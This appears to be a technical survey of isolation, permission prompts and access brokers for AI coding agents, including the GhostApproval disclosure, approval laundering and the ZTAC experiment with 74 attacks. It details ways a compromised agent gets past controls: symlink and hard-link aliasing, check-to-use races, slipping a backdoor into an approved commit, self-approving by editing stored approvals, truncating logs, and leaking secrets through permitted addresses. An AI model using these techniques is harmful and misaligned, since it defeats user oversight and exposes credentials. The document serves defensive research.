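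The virtual machine has its own kernel and file system, and it can access only Claude's settings folder and the folders the user has chosen. Users can share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. Two of the six isolation mechanisms run outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

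In the original design, Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine but kept code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls what the agent's code can reach. That is convincing for code run inside the virtual machine. But the design again has an outer process, and it now depends on that process having no way to run the agent's commands on the user's own system. Local tool servers also moved outside, where Anthropic treats them like any other software the user installs.

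The isolation also makes monitoring harder. Companies often run security software that checks programs for suspicious behavior, and this software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic also keeps credentials out of the virtual machine. They stay in the password store on the user's own system, and the virtual machine receives a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke separately. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up a project, then removes them before the agent starts. On Linux, Claude Code can give sandboxed local commands a placeholder instead of the credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to approved sites.

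The placeholder works for a web service's access token, but generally not for Dana's database password, because most database drivers don't use the proxy. The placeholder also requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy read encrypted traffic. To hide only part of a file, Dana writes a pattern to find the secret. By default, the command can read the real file if the pattern matches nothing.

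For shared folders, Anthropic advises resolving symbolic links before checking whether a path is allowed. This catches links that lead out of an approved folder, but not changes that another program makes after the check.

### Sandlock and decisions that depend on events

A fixed sandbox policy can be too broad for part of a task. If one command installs packages and then runs tests, the policy has to allow network access throughout because the installation needs it, even though the tests may not. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a research sandbox for Linux that can change its restrictions while a command runs.

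Sandlock has the kernel enforce every rule that can be decided in advance. Landlock enforces the limits on folders, and a filter blocks dangerous system calls. Other decisions go to a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox. For example, the kernel pauses a request to start the test runner, and the supervisor can remove network access before letting the request continue. The supervisor recognizes the test runner by the text of the command, which a hostile program could disguise, so Wang and Zheng use the text only to tighten the policy.

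Sandlock is designed to avoid the races that Garfinkel found in earlier monitors. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the requested address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection, so the program can't change the address in between. When a program starts, the kernel has to read its arguments again after the check, so Sandlock first freezes every process that could change them. If it can't, it refuses the request.

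Sandlock leaves path checks to Landlock and doesn't pass path text to the code that makes decisions during a run. But it can collect a command's file changes in a separate folder for the user to review and then keep or discard. In the default version of this feature, the supervisor has to work out which copy of each file to give the command. That repeats part of the kernel's work, which Garfinkel advised against. Wang and Zheng don't test this part against hostile programs.

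Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private files without network access and pass its output to a second stage that can use the network but can't open those files. The split doesn't restrict what the first stage puts in its output, so if that output includes Dana's password, the second stage can send it out.

In Wang and Zheng's tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds when a command started, and Docker took about 44 times as long overall. Checking every network message caused a larger relative slowdown, raising a short round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, but this hardly matters for an agent that waits much longer for its model. All ten checks of the restrictions, which included reading outside a permitted folder and connecting to an unlisted address, gave the expected result. None involved an attacker trying to escape the sandbox.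 Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later, so it can't replace Seatbelt on a Mac.

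## Approval prompts that show a name

When no rule allows or denies a tool call, or a command needs to leave the sandbox, the harness usually asks the user. Dana then has to decide from the text of the prompt alone. If it asks whether the agent may edit `config.txt`, she will probably agree, because the name doesn't suggest anything secret. But `config.txt` is a symbolic link to `.env`, so the edit may change that file.

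### The GhostApproval disclosure

In July 2026, the security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, which reported failures of this kind in six coding assistants. Wiz built a test project in which an ordinary-looking settings file was a symbolic link to a sensitive file in the user's home folder. The project's instructions led the assistant to edit the settings file. All six assistants followed the link and changed the sensitive file, but differed in what they showed the user.

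| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | a prompt with the link's name | rejected the report |
| Cursor | the proposed change, under the link's name | fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | a prompt with the link's path | fixed in version 1.19.6 |
| Amazon Q Developer | an undo button, after the write | fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
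| Windsurf | accept and reject buttons, after the write | acknowledged the report, no fix announced |
| Augment | nothing | acknowledged the report, no fix announced |

Neither Windsurf nor Augment appears to have announced a fix since.

A prompt that showed the file's real location would have helped users of Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, but not users of Amazon Q or Windsurf, because those agents changed the file before the approval buttons appeared. Augment didn't ask for approval. It also followed a link to a mock credentials file outside the project and revealed in the chat what it found.

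In Claude Code, the model's reasoning included the fact that the link led to a shell settings file, but the approval prompt showed only the link's name. The harness can resolve the link itself, without relying on the model. Wiz recommends that harnesses do this before showing a prompt, warn the user if the file is outside the project, and never write before the user has decided.

### Whether a trusted folder settles the matter

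Anthropic told Wiz in February that the case "falls outside our current threat model". The user had confirmed at the start of the session that they trusted the folder, and had then approved the edit. Wiz answers that consent without accurate information is "formally present but substantively empty". It leaves open whether a tool should protect people from deceptive projects or people should recognize such projects themselves.

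Anthropic's position has some force, because a hostile project that the user trusts often has easier ways to do harm. For example, its tests may run with the user's full authority. But the argument is much weaker when the sandbox is on, because the tests then can't write to the home folder, while the edit tool, which runs outside the sandbox, still can. Also, a user who trusts a folder is making a decision about the files in it, and the target of such a link is outside that folder.

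The dispute resumed in November. A Korean news article, *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), covers Claude Code's extension for the code editor VS Code, which has more than 30 million installations. According to a researcher cited in the article, the extension's prompt still showed only the path through the symbolic link in version 2.1.322, although the command-line version showed the real destination. Anthropic again declined to treat this as a vulnerability. It reportedly replied that the prompt itself is a sufficient safeguard and that the details it displays aren't part of the security control.

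That reply is hard to defend. Without accurate details, the user can still stop the agent but can't tell when to. The researcher also asked why the extension requests approval for such writes at all if trusting the folder already covers its links. A folder can also change after the user has trusted it. If an attacker takes over a colleague's account and commits a link to a shared repository, Dana will receive it the next time she syncs her copy.

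### What Claude Code's documentation describes

Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026 describes stricter handling of links. The file tools refuse to edit a link directly. If a write through a linked folder or by a shell command has a path inside the working folders that resolves to a location outside them, Claude Code doesn't approve it automatically, even in the mode that normally accepts edits. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user instead of relying on the automated check, unless an allow rule approves the write. The prompt shows the path that the write resolves to.

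The researcher tested with a new file in a linked folder, which seems to be this case. If the finding is correct, the extension doesn't behave as documented.

It is unclear when the prompts changed. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz that an internal review had led it to ship the warning for edits and writes in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the first warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested. Another security company, Adversa AI, says that Anthropic improved the command-line prompt some weeks after rejecting a related report in May. Adversa's case involved copying files, so the two companies could be describing separate changes.

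### What a 93% approval rate shows

An accurate prompt helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users had approved about 93% of permission prompts. It also said that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and that this effect appeared within weeks of launch.

The 93% approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the user approves 930. The 70 refusals could include all ten harmful requests or none of them. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful user will also approve nearly all of them. To measure attention, Anthropic would need to know how often users approve requests they would have refused had they understood them. It could test this by planting some harmless but clearly wrong requests. Its article says the automated check in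 auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, but gives no matching figure for people.

The figure does show that most prompts interrupt the user without changing what happens, which makes fatigue plausible. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the agent's direction. This can catch a task that drifts off course, but it does little to prevent a single write to the wrong file, which finishes before anyone can interrupt.

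### What an approval has to be tied to

Even if Dana carefully reads an accurate prompt, her approval can cover something other than what she read. In Claude Code, she can approve an edit once or for the rest of the session, and she can save her approval of a command as a rule for future sessions in the same repository. Claude Code offers these longer-lasting approvals only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. Before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while writing a comment on a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment.

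Commey's broker, whose macOS prototype is called ZTAC, ties each approval to one request. When a request needs approval, the broker resolves it and stores a record. The reviewer sees the resolved operation, the rule that applies and the agent's stated reason. If `config.txt` resolves to `.env`, for example, the reviewer sees a request to read `.env`. If the reviewer approves, the agent resubmits the request with the approval's number. The broker then resolves the request again and compares the result with its record.

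For a request r, let

b(r) = (agent, tool, parameters, resolved object, repository state).

An approval of r permits a later request r′ only if b(r′) = b(r), the approval is no more than ten minutes old, and nobody has used it before. Each part rules out a different misuse:

| Part of the approval | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| agent and tool | another agent using the approval, or the same agent using it with another tool |
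| exact parameters | a request with different arguments |
| resolved object | a link that now leads elsewhere, or a replaced file |
| repository state | a commit whose content has changed |
| expiry | use long after the review |
| single use | a second run of the same request |

Commey added two of these parts only after finding flaws in an early version, which tied approvals to the request's parameters but not to the object. An agent requested permission to read a link to a test certificate, and the reviewer approved reading the certificate. A script then pointed the link at `.env`, and the approval still worked because the text of the request was the same. The repairs that Wiz recommends for prompts would not have prevented this, because the prompt was accurate when the reviewer read it. This is a check-to-use race that lasts from when the reviewer sees the prompt until the agent uses the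 approval.

The other flaw involved a commit. An agent staged a typo correction, marking it for inclusion in the next commit, and asked for permission to commit. After the reviewer agreed, the agent staged a file containing a backdoor, and the commit included both changes. Commey fixed this by recording the repository's latest commit and its staged content with the approval. When Commey later removed the object and repository parts as a test, these two attacks succeeded and no others did.

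The repository record doesn't cover unstaged changes, so the broker refuses forms of the commit command that include them. It also omits some branch references, so Commey says approvals for merging or rebasing don't carry the same guarantee. The strictness also causes minor interruptions in ordinary work. If Dana saves `.env` after approving a read, her editor replaces the file, and the agent has to ask again.

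### Permissions that cover more than their text

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, studies a broader version of the problem, without an attacker. In one example, a developer approves a specific commit command in a project with a hook that stages every changed file before each commit. The agent runs exactly the approved command, but the commit includes notes the developer had meant to leave out.

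Wang defines the failure formally. Let G be a permission, c a tool call, and E(c, σ) everything the call does when the machine is in state σ, which includes any installed hooks. Let Perm(c) be the effects that the permission's text covers. Approval laundering occurs if the harness runs c without asking again and either

G does not cover c, or E(c, σ) ⊄ Perm(c).

The study ran Claude Code, with permissions already in its settings, on ordinary tasks. It also tested a defense called Approval Token, mostly by replaying the recorded tool calls.

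| Class | What happened | Without token | With token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | a permitted test command read a file its rule doesn't mention | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | a permitted commit included an extra change | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Temporal | a rule from an earlier session applied in a new one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Delegation | a sub-agent used the main agent's permission | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
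| Tool, by another route | the agent used the shell in place of a permitted web tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Tool, same name | a permitted command name led to a different program | 20 of 20 | not tested |
| Semantic | the command's description left out the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

These rates depend heavily on what Wang takes a permission to cover, which Wang defined in advance instead of asking users. According to Claude Code's documentation, saved command rules apply to future sessions, so the temporal result shows the harness working as described. The earlier session was also simulated. Dana wants her test runner to read a settings file that her rule doesn't name, but a similar read would count as a failure in the study. The results are stronger evidence that a command's text doesn't determine its effects than that users are often harmed.

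The token is a keyed digest, which only someone with a secret key can compute:

token = H(key; user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope, expiry).

Before each call, a hook recomputes the digest from the call's details and looks for a matching token. A call from a sub-agent or a new session produces a different digest, so the hook refuses it. If the permission is a pattern, the arguments field contains the pattern instead of a command, and the hook allows every command that matches the pattern until the token expires.

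Wang's token records who may act, in which session and under which rule, while Commey's approval also records the objects that the names in the request refer to. If somebody redirects a link after the approval, none of the token's seven fields changes. In Wang's prototype, the agent's user account can read the file that holds the key, so an agent could in principle forge a token. Commey's sandbox prevents the agent from accessing the stored approvals.

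Neither kind of record would catch the commit hook, because the hook changes the staged files after the check has passed. Commey's broker avoids the problem by running git with hooks turned off.

A separate paper with a similar title, *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026), proves that this limit applies to any check that sees only the approval record. Suppose two projects produce identical records for a commit, but only one has a hook that adds files. The check can't reliably permit one commit and stop the other. The paper instead ties approvals to a prediction, based on the project's files, of what the command will do. In a test on cases set aside for evaluation, this reduced the number of uncovered effects from 10 to 3. The paper warns that incomplete predictions can give false assurance, and that asking about too many predicted effects would bring back approval fatigue.

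## A broker that authorizes the resolved object, compared with simpler designs

The broker that ties approvals to resolved objects handles all other requests the same way. It decides whether to allow a request based on the object the name leads to, then acts only on that object. The broker is part of ZTAC (Zero-Trust Agent Cells), which also confines the agent and every program it runs. Commey designed it for an agent that an attacker already controls completely, including the model, the harness and any code the agent writes. The attacker may also have planted files in the project beforehand.

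### Ostia, an older design of the same kind

The sandboxing tool Janus checked each path before letting the kernel resolve it again, which left a gap between check and use. Garfinkel described that gap in 2003. *Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004) presents a sandbox that divides the work differently, and argues that resolving the path again can't fix a monitor like Janus, because any part of the path can become a symbolic link after the last check.

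A program in Ostia's sandbox can't open a file or a network connection itself. A small kernel module blocks the system call and hands control to a library inside the program, which sends the request to a helper process outside the sandbox. If the policy allows the request, the helper opens the file and passes the file descriptor back. The program then reads and writes through the descriptor without contacting the helper again.

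A carelessly written helper could still be vulnerable to a race condition, like any program that opens a path. But Garfinkel and colleagues had to write only one helper that opens files safely, whereas Janus depended on how each sandboxed program made its own calls.

Ostia's kernel module took 200 lines of C, compared with 1,400 for the second version of Janus. Opening a file took about 31 microseconds instead of 4. A web server slowed by only 0.5%, but building a small program took almost 25% longer because a build makes so many restricted calls. The researchers treated the build as a worst case that few people would run in a sandbox, but coding agents run builds routinely.

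### How ZTAC handles a request

The agent runs in a cell, a macOS sandbox that blocks almost every operation. The agent can load its own program and system libraries, read its signing key, and connect to one socket, which leads to the broker. It can also see whether a file exists and how large it is. It can't read the contents of the project, start another program or open a network connection, so even its messages to the model go through the broker. Giving the agent direct access to the project would be faster, but then the broker couldn't check reads of sensitive files inside it.

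Suppose Dana's agent asks to read `config.txt`, the symbolic link to her password file.

| Stage | What the broker does | The request for `config.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate | checks the signature and time, and that the request is new | comes from Dana's agent |
| Resolve | finds the object the request would act on | the file at `.env`, with its device and inode numbers |
| Decide | compares the resolved object with the policy | needs approval |
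| Hold | stores the request for a reviewer, if the policy requires one | Dana sees a request to read `.env` |
| Execute | reaches the object again and checks that it is the same one | reads the file if the inode matches |
| Record | signs an entry in a log | notes the decision and the result |

The broker logs each decision before acting on it, and doesn't act if it can't write the entry. Each entry includes a digest of the previous one, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the digest in the next.

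The broker needs authentication even on a single machine, because any process that runs as Dana can connect to the socket. Each agent therefore signs its requests with its own key. The broker also keeps a list of recent requests on disk so that it can still reject a replayed request after a restart.

Programs and web addresses go through the same stages. The broker maps a program's name to one executable, which it chose at startup, and splits a web address into protocol, host and port before checking it. If a site redirects the request, the broker checks the new address too. For git, it also refuses options that can write files, run other programs or select a different repository.

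The default policy has 26 path rules. Reading or writing a likely credentials file needs approval, as does writing a file that another tool may later run. The policy forbids direct writes to git's own records, and it leaves every other file in the project open to the agent. Let W be the paths inside the project and D the paths that a rule restricts. Leaving aside files the agent wrote itself, it can read the file behind a name n without approval only if

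c(n) is in W, c(n) is not in D, and res(n) has exactly one hard link.

W is an allow list and D is a deny list. The agent cannot read a file outside the project unless the project contains a hard link to it, in which case the read needs approval. A file inside the project that has only one name is protected only if a rule covers it.

The exception for files the agent wrote avoids pointless prompts. An agent that writes a test certificate can read it back without a prompt as long as the content hasn't changed.

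### One policy for the broker and the programs it starts

The broker can resolve the paths the agent requests, but it doesn't handle the files a program opens while running. The broker therefore starts each program in a Seatbelt sandbox and generates the sandbox's profile from the same path rules. The program can read the project, its own tools and the system libraries, but it can write only in the project and a temporary folder. It can't use the network or start other processes.

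The broker applies the first rule that matches, while Seatbelt applies the last, so the broker reverses the order of its rules when it translates them for Seatbelt. Programs cannot ask for approval, so the sandbox refuses any request the broker would hold for approval. A rule against reading a file also blocks writing to it. macOS treats linking or renaming a file as a write, so this prevents a program from giving `.env` a new name.

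Seatbelt resolves symbolic links but can't detect an existing hard link to a protected file. The broker therefore does not start any program while a regular file in the project has more than one link. This rule also blocks harmless projects, such as a repository cloned from another folder on the same disk, because git may use hard links to save space.

Commey compared the broker and Seatbelt on 52 combinations of path and access. All 52 gave the result specified in advance, including three where the broker and Seatbelt are designed to differ.

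With the default rules, Dana's names for the password file would work like this on a Mac:

| Name | The agent requests it | A program opens it |
|---|---|---|
| `.env` | held for approval | refused |
| `config.txt`, a symbolic link | held, shown as `.env` | refused |
| `.ENV` | held, shown as `.env` | refused |
| `CHANGELOG.txt`, a hard link | held for approval | no program can start |
| `backup.txt`, a copy | allowed | allowed |

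No program will run in Dana's project until she removes the hard link. Her editor may lift this restriction by accident the next time it saves `.env`, because the save leaves the old file with only one name, `CHANGELOG.txt`. Programs can then run again, and the agent can read the old password in that file without approval.

Ostia's helper opens files for every program in the sandbox, including those that other programs start. In ZTAC, only the agent's own requests get the full check on the object. Programs open files themselves, and the kernel compares the resolved paths with the rules, so ZTAC needs the extra restriction on hard links.

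### The experiment with 74 attacks

Commey tested ZTAC and four simpler configurations on a small Python project that contained a password file. A second agent had its own workspace, and a home folder outside the project and that workspace held a login key. Each secret was a unique string.

After each attack, the test checked what had happened, such as whether a secret appeared in a response or a file had changed. Eight attacks planted files for another tool to run later. In three of them, the test ran that tool in place of the developer. In the other five, which used editor tasks or agent hooks, it only checked whether the planted file contained the attacker's commands. Commey scripted the attacks instead of getting a model to carry them out, so the results measure the controls and not a model's willingness to follow bad instructions.

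The four simpler configurations were:

- **Direct access:** every request goes through.
- **Allowlist:** the system checks the text of paths, the git subcommand and the network host, but doesn't resolve links.
- **Command sandbox:** the allowlist remains, and each program runs in a sandbox that permits reading everywhere but writing only in the project and a temporary folder, with no network.
- **Broker alone:** the full broker is in place, but the agent's own process is unconfined.

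The table counts the attacks that succeeded.

| Kind of attack | Total | Direct access | Allowlist | Command sandbox | Broker alone | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Running programs | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Files for other tools | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
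| Agent's process acts directly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 74 | 74 | 66 | 56 | 12 | 2 |

The command sandbox did poorly largely because it let programs read everything and had no rules for files inside the project. The broker on its own stopped none of the ten attacks in which the agent's process bypassed it. That process could read the login key, approve its own request by editing the stored approvals, and cut off the end of the log. These are failures of complete mediation, since a broker can't protect a file that the agent can open without it.

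Full ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for review. In the two that succeeded, the agent sent a secret, encoded or split into pieces, to an address the policy allowed.

The 14 held requests count as contained because nobody approved them. When Commey removed the approval requirement, the number of successful attacks rose from 2 to 20. If a reviewer approved everything, ZTAC would probably let through closer to 20 attacks than 2, though still far fewer than 56.

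Ten attacks reproduce the mechanisms of incidents that other researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026, including GhostApproval. The allowlist failed to stop all ten and the command sandbox failed to stop six, while ZTAC blocked seven and held three. This is the most persuasive part of the test because other people found these weaknesses in real products. However, Commey chose which incidents to include and ran the attacks only in the test project.

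### Which defenses mattered

Commey also removed defenses from ZTAC one or two at a time. The main results were:

| Defense removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval requirement | 18 |
| Path rules in the program sandbox | 7 |
| Resolving names before deciding | 5 |
| Authentication | 3 |
| Program sandbox | 2 |
| Walk through folders without following links | 0 |
| Ban on starting processes | 0 |
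| Both the walk and the process ban | 1 |

Without resolution, the broker checked only the harmless name `config.txt` and allowed the read. It also allowed access through hard links and through a link to a protected settings folder. It still blocked the alternative spelling `.ENV` because its rules ignore case.

The seven attacks that rules in the program sandbox stopped all came from scripts that read or changed protected files within the project. A sandbox that only keeps programs inside the project can't stop these attacks, so it wouldn't protect Dana's password, which is inside her project.

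The figure of two for the whole program sandbox understates its usefulness. Without the sandbox, ZTAC refuses to run Python at all, which stops most attacks through Python but also stops ordinary work that needs it.

The walk and the process ban both defend against swapping a folder for a symbolic link. The swap worked in all ten trials with both defenses off, and in none of ten with either one on. Ten trials can't rule out a rare failure, but the design gives a better reason to trust the result, because the walk fails if it meets a link and the ban leaves no background process to make the swap.

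These counts don't measure how important each defense is. They depend on how many attacks of each kind Commey wrote, and a defense can score zero because another defense blocks the same attacks.

### What ZTAC costs

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations and 4 of 7 longer workflows. The allowlist and the command sandbox completed every operation and workflow. The three workflows ZTAC failed were building a project using a second process, setting up a virtual environment (a separate set of Python packages), and committing all changed files without staging them first.

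In one failed operation, a Python program tried to read its configuration from the environment file, much as Dana's tests do. Her tests wouldn't get as far as reading the file, because npm needs to start the test runner as a separate process.

The 46 operations produced eight approval prompts, about one for every six. A simulated reviewer approved all eight, so the test doesn't show how well people would judge the prompts.

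A request that did nothing took 4.0 milliseconds. Saving the request to disk to prevent reuse took about 3.6 milliseconds of that, while resolution and the policy decision took 0.012 milliseconds. Starting Python took 26 milliseconds instead of 8. These delays hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for its model, and the lost workflows are a much bigger drawback.

The broker also handles only one request at a time, so a long test run by one agent makes the others wait. The second version of Janus had a similar bottleneck. When Garfinkel and colleagues divided a million file operations among 100 processes, Janus took 18 times as long as with one process. Ostia gave each process its own helper and barely slowed down.

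Commey can't simply copy that arrangement. To write a file, the broker checks what is at the target and then replaces it in a separate step. The design requires that no other request or agent program run between the two steps. This rule doesn't cover Dana's editor, so ZTAC doesn't guarantee the result if she changes the project during a request.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ban on starting processes by putting the agent and all its programs in one virtual machine and the file server in another. Hardware protection separates the two machines from each other and from the host. The second machine checks every file request the first sends out against a policy, so a build can start any number of processes.

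On a development board, this design reduced file system performance by less than 15% and network bandwidth by half or more. The board only approximates the protected hardware, which wasn't yet for sale. Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed and argued that the design is secure, but didn't test it against a set of attacks as Commey did.

### Flaws in ZTAC itself

While extending the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws that the existing attacks had missed. Besides the two involving approvals, they were:

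- The file reader refused a symbolic link only in the last part of a path, so a swapped folder could redirect it.
- A rule protected everything inside a folder with a certain name, but a script could fill another folder and then give it that name.
- The rules distinguished capital letters, so a new file could escape a rule that another tool's spelling would have matched.
- The broker inserted file names into the sandbox profile without proper escaping, so part of a name could become a rule.
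- The broker held reads of files with several hard links, but programs could read the same files without approval.
- A setting meant to stop git from running external comparison programs broke its ordinary comparison command.

The last is an ordinary bug, but the other five are gaps between names and objects, which this system was built to close. They arose where a later step relied on a name again, as when the file reader reopened a path or Seatbelt applied a rule the broker had written. Checking the object once isn't enough if the next component receives only its name. A design that passes an open file from one step to the next, as Ostia does, has fewer places for this mistake.

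Commey fixed all eight and added a test for each. The result of 2 successes in 74 was therefore measured on the repaired system, partly with attacks written to confirm the repairs. It gives little indication of how many similar flaws remain, especially since Commey reports that extending the suite "kept finding new aliases".

### How fair the comparison is

One person designed ZTAC, the attacks and the simpler configurations, with help from coding agents. The tests used a client program and one small project instead of a commercial agent working on a large codebase.

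The command sandbox imitates shipped products but leaves out some of their protections. In the seven file attacks it failed to stop, the agent either read `.env` under some name or followed a symbolic link out of the project. With Dana's `Read(.env)` rule, Claude Code's two-path test and its documented handling of writes through links should stop or hold at least four of the seven.

Direct access, the allowlist and the command sandbox also fail against every attack that forges requests, misuses approvals or acts from the agent's own process. These 21 attacks mostly test features that those configurations don't have, or assume that the attacker controls the harness. Of the other 53 attacks, the allowlist fails against 45, the command sandbox against 35 and ZTAC against 2. The order stays the same, but the command sandbox's failure rate drops from about three-quarters to about two-thirds.

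The broker alone also loses only two of those 53. If Dana trusts her harness and worries only about the model's requests to it, most of the benefit comes from the broker and the program sandboxes. The cell around the agent matters when an attacker can run code in the harness's own process.

The results may not carry over to Linux, since Commey hasn't built a Linux version. Landlock's rules only grant access, so ZTAC's rules against particular files would need another mechanism. *Aegis OS* (2026), which also combines controlled file tools with sandboxes for programs, uses bubblewrap on Linux to cover users' home folders with empty ones and restore only selected folders. This can hide Dana's login keys, but her password file is in the project folder that the agent needs.

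### The lack of a shared test

Independent tests on a common set of attacks would settle much of this, but they are rare. Mohammadreza Rashidi's survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, includes five on isolation and six on access control and capabilities. None of them compares a mechanism from one group with one from the other on a shared benchmark. We therefore can't tell from these papers whether PORTICO stops more attacks than a sandbox, or how much combining the two would help.

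The survey's search wasn't exhaustive, and two of the five isolation papers are mainly about letting a person take over from an agent and undoing its changes quickly. Rashidi also overstates when writing that all eleven papers used attacks their own authors had constructed, because Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on the existing benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent. There still seems to be a gap between the two groups, and Commey's experiment fills only part of it, using a sandbox that imitates the shipped ones.

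*SideKernel* (2026) does score agent sandboxes on common pass-or-fail tests, but these measure whether a sandbox supports ordinary tasks, not whether it stops attacks.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) comes closer to a shared test of security. It adapts attacks from RedCode, an existing collection of risky code, and combines them with real programming tasks. The resulting 340 attacks cover 85 goals, each attempted in four ways: through an instruction in the task, a malicious tool, a planted script, or code in the repository. The paper's own system pauses a program's requests to the kernel. A fixed list or an earlier decision settles some of these requests, and a language model judges the rest.

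| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 71% |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules for tool calls | 29% | 64% |
| Drift, checks tool calls against a plan | 84% | 67% |
| Llama Guard, a model that screens each tool call | 11% | 1% |
| AgentSentinel, a model that reviews events afterwards | 34% | 76% |
| AgentBouncer | 11% | 73% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed list alone | 0% | 8% |

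The fixed list stopped every attack, so it would have ranked first on containment alone, but it also stopped the agent from changing the source code.

The comparison doesn't include any of the shipped sandboxes or a broker like ZTAC's. AgentBouncer also lets the kernel carry out an approved request, an arrangement that the Linux manual calls prone to races. None of the four attack routes was designed to exploit such a race, so the 11% doesn't show how AgentBouncer would do against an agent that changes what a name refers to after the check.

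## What remains undecided when the right object is checked

Suppose Dana had a broker that never mistook one file for another. Her test runner would still need the password in `.env`, and she would still want to keep that password from the agent that starts the tests. Identifying a file correctly doesn't show why a program is requesting its content, where that content will go, or which program will later run a file that the agent writes.

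### A file that the compiler may read and the agent may not

Roy has Dana's problem on a larger scale. Roy's agent edits a program that simulates fluid flow, compiles it, and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. Some of the source files contain unpublished models, or models whose license forbids sharing the algorithms. If the agent reads these files, their text becomes part of a transcript that leaves the machine. But the compiler has to read them to build the program.

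The permission rules and the sandbox cannot distinguish the two reads, because the agent and the compiler run under the same user account and the agent's shell starts the compiler. The reads differ only in their purpose and in where the content goes.

Database researchers call this kind of rule purpose-based access control. Roy cites a 2008 paper by Byun and Li that lists three ways for a system to determine the purpose of a request. It can ask the requester, who may lie. It can register each program for a fixed purpose, which fails for a program with several uses, such as a build. Or it can infer the purpose, which is hard to do accurately.

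Roy's fifteen routes to the protected text divide up like this between the permission rules and the sandbox:

| | Sandbox covers the route | Sandbox doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules cover it | 2 | 1 |
| Permission rules don't | 7 | 5 |

The built-in read tool is the only route that the permission rules alone cover. On each of the five uncovered routes, the agent makes a program read the file under a name that the rules already permit. The compiler is the hardest of these to deal with, because it needs access to the source text for the build and can print that text as well as compile it.

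The classification has 60 entries, including those for the container and the agent's instruction file, and most were inferred rather than tested. Roy took four directly from the rules and five from the vendor's statements about its own product. Another 21 follow from those statements or from how shells work, and the remaining 30 follow from the setup. For example, the container can't block any route because it mounts the project folder, which contains the protected files.

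According to Roy, a sufficient check would need four properties:

- It takes place when a program opens the file, not when a command starts.
- Permission to read doesn't pass to other programs that the permitted reader starts.
- The agent can't gain the permission by starting the permitted reader.
- It limits what the reader may hand back.

Roy found no system that stops the agent from using the compiler's permission by starting the compiler, and offers no way to enforce the limit on output. These two requirements overlap, because it would hardly matter who started the compiler if it could not return anything secret.

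Type enforcement is a partial answer. An SELinux policy could let the compiler's domain read the protected files while denying the agent's domain access to them. This could meet the first two requirements, but the agent could still run the compiler and read its output. An administrator would also have to load the policy.

A separate build broker is another partial answer, and Roy thinks an ordinary user could deploy it. A second account owns the protected files, which are kept outside the agent's file tree. The agent submits only a revision of its own code. The broker builds that revision with a recipe the agent can't edit, then returns a filtered reply.

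The broker's safety and usefulness now depend on its filter. A compiler error often quotes the line it rejects, so returning the message may disclose part of a protected file. If the broker returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent can't use the messages to correct its work. A person also has to maintain the build recipe. Roy recommends the broker for protected files that are stable and separate from the code the agent edits, but not for files that are themselves under development.

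In Roy's current setup, the agent may see ordinary error messages and the compiled program, which contains the models' numerical constants. Dana can't compromise as much, because her test runner executes the agent's code instead of only translating it.

### Content that leaves through a permitted exit

Once a program has read a password from `.env`, the password can end up in a log, an encoded string or the model's context. Each of these is a new object that a check on the original file doesn't cover. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a key to upload software to a server. The access rules have to let the agent read the key, but they don't ensure that it sends the key only to that server.

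*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyzes eleven real attacks on agents and finds that all of them involved a failure to control information flow, but only three involved a failure of complete mediation, which means checking every access. The eleven aren't a random sample, and many are cases of data theft. Still, they suggest that complete mediation would still allow many leaks.

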